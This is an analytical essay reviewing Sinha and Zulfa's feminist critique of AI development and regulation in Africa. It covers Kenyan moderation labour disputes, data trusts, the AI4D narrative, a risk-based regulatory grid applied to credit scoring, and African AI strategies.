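Sinha and Zulfa's labour example is Sama, a company in Nairobi that hired young Kenyans to label text for OpenAI. The labels helped train a system to detect toxic content for ChatGPT. The workers earned about $1.32 an hour labelling graphic material about child sexual abuse, murder, suicide and torture. Sinha and Zulfa call this kind of work "largely meaningless", which seems unfair to the workers. Somebody has to label such material to train software to block it, and the importance of the job makes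 the pay harder to defend.

The Kenyan lawsuits mostly concern content moderation, a related job in which people review social media posts. Daniel Motaung, a former Facebook moderator, sued Sama over working conditions in May 2022. In March 2023, 43 more moderators went to court, arguing that Meta, Facebook's owner, was responsible because it benefited from their work and controlled parts of it. Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba (2026) report in *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* that the dispute reached Kenya's president. A Kenyan respondent told Zulfa that the High Court had twice recognised moderators as Meta's employees.

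Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that thirty former moderators are suing for an average of 120 million shillings each. One accuses Meta and Sama of intimidation and of dismissing people who didn't comply. In November 2026, Ngugi reported in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* that moderators who say the job damaged their mental health were still asking who is accountable.

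A newer case combines surveillance with bad working conditions. In February 2026, Sama workers told Swedish journalists that they had watched people undress, use the toilet and have sex in footage from Meta's camera glasses. Meta then ended its contract with Sama, and 1,108 workers got six days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw*. Sama said it had tried to keep the work, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). HapaKenya (2026) reports that Kenya's data protection regulator confirmed on 31 March that it was investigating the glasses.

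The Next Web suggests that the workers lost their jobs because they spoke out. The timing fits, but doesn't prove it. Either way, the case is a problem for Sinha and Zulfa's proposal in the Handbook to make hidden workers visible, because a client embarrassed by the exposure can leave. The workers would also need protection against losing their jobs.

None of this labour evidence distinguishes between women and men. Women may find some of the work especially distressing, for example if they have experienced the kind of violence they must watch, but the lawsuits concern moderators in general.

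Sinha and Zulfa write that the Katanga region of the Democratic Republic of Congo has about 70% of the world's cobalt mines. In their account, women, many with children on their backs, and teenage boys dig there without protective equipment for a dollar or two a day. Their only source is the book *Cobalt Red*. They overstate the case by saying that every lithium-ion battery contains cobalt, when one common type contains none, and by describing only hand-digging, although industrial mines produce most Congolese cobalt. The connection with AI is also loose, because phones and electric cars would need batteries without it, but the women's working conditions deserve attention either way.

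### Inclusion as a trap

In the Handbook, Sinha and Zulfa want datasets to include more women and disadvantaged people, but they also condemn the mining of personal data. They try to reconcile these positions by asking for data collection that is "not exploitative but inclusive", and two of their invented stories suggest what they mean.

In "Inclusion as a trap", a charity offers digital education to children in a refugee camp. A multinational technology company secretly owns the charity and takes data from the pupils and their guardians to build a race-detection model for border control. The people running the camp don't know this. In "Mutually beneficial AI", a developer needs more data for a cancer-diagnosis tool, explains this to the public, and gets the data from people who want the tool to exist.

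The first story is too easy a case, because hardly anyone would defend the company. Suppose instead that the company told the parents everything and they agreed because there was no other school. Their consent still wouldn't be meaningful. Sinha and Zulfa would shut the programme down, but then the children would lose their lessons. It would be better to ban the border model and make the company keep paying for the school, if anyone had the power to do so.

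The cancer story also leaves out who benefits. Even if Ugandan women were told honestly what their scans were for and happily contributed them, they might find that only hospitals in Europe could afford the tool.

No panellist at the IGF directly answered the question of who owned the data in CloudWalk's facial recognition deal in Zimbabwe. Neither the government nor the company would necessarily act in the interests of the women whose faces were in it. Representative data can protect women from the system's mistakes, such as being arrested in place of someone else, but it can also harm them by helping the police identify them after a protest.

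The two demands are compatible in principle, but they conflict in practice because the same pictures can serve both purposes. Someone has to decide which uses to allow. Sinha and Zulfa suggest collective control, including data trusts, in which trustees manage data for a group and have a duty to act in its interest.

Suppose 5,000 Luganda-speaking women record their voices and place the recordings in a trust. The trustees let a developer use them to build a spoken health service, on condition that the service is free in Uganda, but refuse a police force that wants to identify callers. One woman would have little chance of winning such terms, because a developer could do without her voice but might not easily replace 5,000. The trustees could also forbid developers to use anonymised recordings for profiling, which individual consent doesn't prevent.

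Collective control of data is a better idea than paying each woman for hers. Sinha pointed out at the IGF that advertisers are more interested in the data of people who can afford luxuries, so a market would reward the women who need the money least. He also said collective control still needed workable models and experiments. Huang and colleagues likewise favour collective data rights, which makes the lack of a tested example more pressing.

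A trust would have problems of its own. Men could dominate the trustees, as they dominated the benefits of the Namibian conservation scheme. Once a developer has a copy of the recordings, the trustees would need audits and a court to enforce their conditions. They could do little about photographs already copied from social media. They might have bargained with CloudWalk over a collection of face images they controlled, but they couldn't have stopped Zimbabwe's government from filming people in the street unless the law also bound the government.

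## Her case against AI for Development and the rules she proposes

Trustees can bargain over how a developer uses women's recordings, but the government decides whether to spend its money on AI. Bobina Zulfa thinks African governments often decide this badly because they treat any new technology as progress.

She and Sinha call this attitude techno-chauvinism, Meredith Broussard's term for the belief that a technological solution is always the best one. In the Principles paper, they write that it makes people indifferent to both the benefits and the risks of a particular system. Zulfa told the IGF audience that she recognised AI's potential and wanted African women to benefit from it. She wanted governments to ask how a system would work for their people before accepting it.

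A project described in Bot Populi's *AI Is Africa’s New Development Mantra, But Can It Fix Development?* is a good test of her question. The charity Action Against Hunger and its partners monitor and predict drought to anticipate malnutrition. A techno-chauvinist would fund this work without finding out whether better forecasts would help. They could save lives if food usually arrives late because nobody saw the drought coming, but they will do very little if aid agencies already know where children are starving and can't afford the food.

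### The AI for Development narrative

Zulfa's 2025 essay criticizes the belief that AI will somehow bring about Africa's development. In the opening published by APC, she writes that governments, regional bodies, foreign donors, civil society, grassroots movements and technologists promote this "AI for Development" (AI4D) narrative. She argues that unequal power has shaped Africa's part in the global AI industry, so policymakers should rethink what AI4D means in practice.

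Some of the promoters of AI for Development have an obvious interest in the result. Wilton Park's *Harnessing and adopting AI* (2026) reports on a dialogue, held in partnership with Google and the British foreign ministry, about how emerging economies could "leapfrog" older models of development by building public services around AI. Devex's *How the development sector is finding its own way with AI* reports that OpenAI's Africa lead presented the company's work on access and literacy at an AI4D conference in Barcelona.

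Still, Zulfa's list is so broad that it seems to leave almost no one to disagree. A village group that wants a crop-disease app and a company that wants a government contract may both talk about development and mean different things. Commercial power explains the company's enthusiasm better than the village group's. *Artificial intelligence for development (AI4D)* (2025), an article in the journal *Big Data & Society*, identifies five perspectives on AI for development, many of them contested.

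The Principles paper gives a more concrete example of unequal power. In January 2021 Kenya introduced a 1.5% tax on digital companies' sales, hoping to raise 13.9 billion shillings over three years. In early 2023 the International Monetary Fund backed a global minimum tax for multinationals and proposed that Kenya drop its digital tax. Sinha and Zulfa call this digital colonialism. They also write that African countries accept unfavourable digital trade agreements as a condition of aid.

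The tax case shows how foreign pressure can limit a government's choices, but Kenya would lose money only if the global system brought in less than its own tax. Sinha and Zulfa don't compare the two, although they mention that the proposal would also change which countries may tax these companies. The case is also about who profits from technology, which is separate from whether it works, since a drought forecast could save a child in Turkana even if all the profit went to California.

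Zulfa wants policymakers to start from the continent's intertwined crises and ask what AI could really do about each. That's the right order, but it leaves open who chooses the crises and which projects should lose their funding. Stimson Center's *Needs and Wants* makes a similar feminist criticism, that foreign governments, companies and donors often define the problems AI is supposed to solve. Research ICT Africa's *Rewriting the rules for an era of Just AI* (2026) reports that participants at a conference in Africa agreed that global AI rules ignore deeper inequalities.

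### The case for adoption

Bridget Boakye argued for AI adoption at the IGF session. She led AI work at the Tony Blair Institute, which advises governments. She said that officials can't oversee a technology they don't understand, so governments should learn what AI can do and test it responsibly. She added that responsible AI would help attract foreign investment.

Boakye also cited her institute's survey on trust in AI, which covered Nigeria, South Africa, Egypt and Kenya among other countries. People in emerging markets accepted uses of AI more readily than people in richer countries did, and they hoped it would improve welfare, health and farming. These findings are a reason to take African demand for AI seriously, but they don't show that the systems work. Yolanda Lannquist warned in the same session that enthusiasm could outpace testing.

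The two sides agree more than they seem to. Boakye warned twice against overselling AI, and she found reports of imported surveillance technology in southern Africa "really sort of scary". The Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* lists "power asymmetries" among the problems that regulation must tackle. They disagree mainly about how governments should learn. Learning by using AI is sensible when an official tries out software that drafts letters, since the official can correct the mistakes. It's much riskier with a welfare system, where mistakes harm hungry families.

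Okolo (2025), in *AI is not Africa's savior*, takes a position between Zulfa's and Boakye's. At a summit in Rwanda in April 2025, she came across a report claiming that AI was "the Only Way to Transform Critical Sectors in Sub-Saharan Africa". It was handed out at a session sponsored by Google, another technology company and a university. She points out that African governments are probably the continent's largest market for AI products, so sellers have good reason to exaggerate.

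But Okolo also thinks the enthusiasm could do some good even if the AI disappoints, because AI needs electricity, internet connections and educated workers, which are useful for other things too. Kristophina Shilongo, who had lived through eight-hour power cuts in South Africa, had worried at the forum that AI would instead draw attention away from building energy infrastructure. Which of them is right depends on where the infrastructure is built, since a power line for a data centre outside Nairobi may do nothing for a rural clinic.

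Okolo's technical arguments have held up less well. She wrote that AI was "quite far from being generally intelligent", but AI systems have since become much more capable, so their weakness is now a poor reason for caution. Her point about priorities still holds, because even an excellent diagnostic model is useless to a clinic with no electricity.

### How the Handbook's procedure works

The Handbook is a more practical document than the essay. In it, Sinha and Zulfa give policymakers questions to ask about a proposed system, grouped under five values:

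- **Agency:** Must people use it? Can they control it? Is there a vast disparity between the system's user and the person it affects?
- **Equality, dignity and non-discrimination:** Does it predict human behaviour? Is it likely to affect women or other groups at risk?
- **Safety:** How likely and how severe is the harm, and can anyone estimate this with existing knowledge?
- **Accountability:** Can a human supervise it and reassess its decisions? Is a private company involved?
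- **Privacy:** Does it use personal data, even in anonymised form?

The answers help a government choose a form of regulation. Legislation is binding and carries penalties, but Sinha and Zulfa think it covers only harms that people can directly identify and prove. Under self-regulation, companies write their own codes, which can cover more kinds of harm, but nobody can properly enforce them. Co-regulation lies between the two, with the government setting the goals and supervising while industry writes the detailed standards.

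Sinha and Zulfa also claim that all ethical AI is "necessarily legal". This is strange for feminists to write in Uganda, where a chatbot that gives lesbians honest sexual-health advice might well break the law.

A grid then matches the regulator's response to the risk:

| Likelihood of harm | Severity | Examples | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The state predicts crime, credit risk or school dropouts with incomplete data and no thorough impact assessment | Ban until someone fixes the problems |
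| Low | High | Flood or crop-price forecasts that use good data but could ruin people if wrong | State-run human rights impact assessment, with external verification |
| High | Low | Traffic management, or pilots whose data and methods are still unclear | Strong redress, so that even one injured person can get compensation |
| Low | Low | Well-planned systems with good data and no direct effect on rights | Light regulation and industry codes |

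If nobody can reasonably estimate the likelihood or severity of harm, the government must not deploy the system. Shilongo gave the best defence of this rule at the IGF session when she said that a lack of evidence of harm is different from evidence that there is no harm.

The Handbook builds on Sinha's 2020 research, which concerned AI in "public functions". That may be why the ban applies to cases where "the state is involved", wording that matters a great deal for credit scoring.

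### Credit scoring, step by step

Suppose a private lender in Kampala wants to use an app to score loan applicants from their phone records. Borrowers may have little choice but to use it, even though no law requires them to. They also suffer from the mistakes of software that the lender controls. The software predicts behaviour, affects women and uses personal data, so nearly every answer supports strict regulation.

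The severity of the harm is fairly clear. A woman refused a loan may be unable to stock her market stall, and one who gets a loan she can't repay may be worse off still. Its likelihood is harder to estimate. Suppose 1,000 women apply and the lender approves 600, of whom 540 (90%) repay. The lender will probably be pleased, but it can't tell from its records how many of the 400 women it refused would also have repaid.

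To find out how many of the 400 refused women would have repaid, the lender could run a pilot, lending to 100 of them picked at random. If 80 repaid, then roughly 320 of the 400 would probably have repaid. If only 30 did, the figure would be about 120, and the model's refusals would look much more reasonable.

Applied strictly, though, the rule against deployment would forbid this pilot, because nobody can yet estimate the harm. The lender could not then collect the evidence that could lift the ban.

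Sinha and Zulfa are inconsistent about credit scoring. Their grid lists credit rating among the uses to ban until fixed. In the accompanying text, they agree that harm from credit scoring is both likely and severe, but instead of a ban they suggest mandatory pilots, limits on the data lenders may use, and data standards certified by a committee of government and industry. They give predictive policing the same risk rating and say governments should ban it until the data improves.

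The grid's wording narrows the contradiction, because the ban might not apply to a private lender, which isn't part of the state. In that case, though, the ban wouldn't protect a woman refused a loan by a private app. A better rule would ban general use but allow small pilots in which the lender, not the borrower, bears the cost of bad loans. The regulator could then use the results to decide whether to license the model.

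Sinha and Zulfa want the limits on data to cover proxies, meaning facts that stand in for other facts. For example, a lender that may not use an applicant's sex could still guess it from purchases of sanitary pads. They also want lenders to explain why an algorithm is more accurate than traditional scoring.

### Letting a person check the decision

The Handbook proposes retrospective adequation for opaque models. Under this rule, the system must give a human supervisor enough information about the model and the data to reassess its decision independently, using ordinary human reasoning.

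The idea comes from Sinha, who co-presented it in January 2019 as "post facto adequation" and later received Mozilla funding to work on it. In *Navigating Transparency in EU's AI Act*, he bases it on administrative law, under which public bodies must record reasons for their decisions. He wants to "sidestep the black-box" by having the supervisor judge the case from the same information as the model, without needing to follow every calculation inside it. In *A Public Administration Route to Algorithmic Transparency III*, he argues for extending such principles to private sectors such as finance, which would be necessary to cover the Kampala lender.

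Sinha's version is stricter than the Handbook's in one respect, because it lets a model influence a high-risk decision only if a human could look at the data and reach the same conclusion. This seems reasonable for loans, since a lender can give up a little accuracy to provide reasons a borrower can dispute. But if a model could spot tumours that no doctor can see, the rule would stop doctors from using that ability, which is the model's main advantage.

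A human reviewer could also repeat the model's mistake. Someone checking the record of a shared phone would see the same missed payments, so the woman needs a chance to say that they were her husband's.

Reviews also take time. If a large lender refused 1,000 people a day and spent ten minutes reviewing each case, it would need about 167 hours of work a day, or 21 people working eight-hour days. Reviewing only appeals would take less time, but the lender would have to tell people why it had refused them.

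### Equality duties and gender impact assessments

Sinha and Zulfa also recommend an equality duty for law enforcement and financial services, because they want governments to look for discrimination before anybody complains. The duty requires public authorities to give "due regard" to eliminating discrimination and advancing equality of opportunity.

The duty they describe binds public bodies, so it would apply to the Kampala lender only indirectly, through whichever authority licenses it. That authority might have to compare refusals for women and men before approving the model. "Due regard" is also a fairly weak phrase, because an official can consider a problem carefully and still do nothing about it. The Handbook's list of characteristics includes sex, race and disability but not poverty or language, which is surprising given how much the two authors write about both.

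A gender impact assessment asks how a policy or service will meet the needs of women, men and people of other genders. Sinha and Zulfa take its four steps from the Equality Institute: define the problem, understand the context, compare the options and make recommendations. They add an intersectional analysis and want officials to repeat the assessment throughout a system's design and use. In the lender's case, it might be useful to compare women who own a phone with women who share one.

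### Could a small regulator do this?

Boakye told the IGF audience that about 33 African countries had data protection laws in early 2022, but only 18 had an authority to enforce them. Lannquist said that governments often lacked the money for a responsible AI office. In the Principles paper, Sinha and Zulfa admit that most governments can't yet carry out algorithmic impact assessments. The new commissions and standards body they propose would need many of the same scarce experts.

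A regulator with six assessors could finish only twelve assessments a year if each took two of them three months, far too few to cover every lending app, school and police force. The Handbook's questions would still help it choose which systems to assess, because an official could establish in an afternoon whether a system is compulsory or predicts human behaviour. The regulator could then make the companies with the riskiest systems pay for outside assessments, and check a few of them closely. Sinha's own suggestion at the forum was to learn from older regulators elsewhere, including the American practice of making an example of large companies.

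Public purchasing may be an even better place to start, because a ministry buying software can demand evidence before it pays, without waiting for a new law. The Handbook recommends diverse procurement teams that include people from the community a system is meant to serve, with funding to train them.

### The extinction dispute

Sinha and Zulfa begin the Handbook by criticising reports of a survey in which half of more than 700 researchers reportedly saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. They argue that people who fear AI and people who hype it both credit statistical models with sentient, superhuman abilities, which draws attention away from "far more prosaic" dangers.

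The first part of this argument is weak. A loan-scoring program is also a statistical model, and Sinha and Zulfa rightly think it can do serious damage without being sentient. How dangerous a system is depends on what it can do and whether people can control it. AI systems now carry out long programming jobs on their own and have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so calling them "essentially statistical models" gives no reason to think they are safe.

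The claim about attention is easier to test. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi did so in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Headlines about catastrophic risk made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. The experiments measured public opinion, so a small regulator or a donor with a fixed budget could still neglect one danger to work on the other.

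Governments have also started to take the larger risks seriously. In November 2023, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were among the countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

The Handbook's rules fit that warning better than its introduction does. Sinha and Zulfa write that a severe enough harm may deserve more scrutiny even if it is unlikely, and that nobody should deploy a system whose risks they can't estimate. Applied to the most powerful AI models, this would be stricter than what many people worried about extinction ask for.

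### African AI policy since the Handbook

By April 2026, 17 African countries had national AI strategies, according to APC's *Is gender surviving Africa's AI policy boom?*. The African Union adopted a continental strategy in 2024 that includes a focus on gender equality and recommends impact assessments to identify harms. This overlaps with the Handbook, but that isn't evidence that Zulfa influenced the strategy. The Handbook did draw on the Union's work, citing its earlier data policy framework in support of collective data rights.

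APC criticises the strategy for treating gender mainly as a matter of inclusion. It says gender should also shape decisions about infrastructure, investment and public purchasing. A scholarship for women programmers is welcome, but it won't help a woman who was wrongly refused a loan because of a lending model. The Handbook is better on this point because it makes the question about women part of the decision on whether to allow a system.

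The strategy also has the weakness Zulfa sees in AI4D. Just Security's *Africa’s AI Strategies Cannot Say No* argues that the Union uses "development" on both sides of every tension it identifies. For example, the Union asks foreign partners to help speed up the use of AI for development while warning that foreign AI may undermine national sovereignty. A minister could cite the strategy to justify either signing or rejecting a contract with a foreign company.

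One of the Handbook's tests would help that minister decide. For predictive policing, Sinha and Zulfa require the government to show that no reasonable alternative exists. They don't extend this test to the rest of the public sector, but it would also suit any AI project promoted as development. The ministry would have to show that spending the money on the project would do more good than spending it on nurses, food or electricity. The East African Community, to which Uganda and Kenya belong, is still developing its strategy for 2026 to 2031 and could include such a test.
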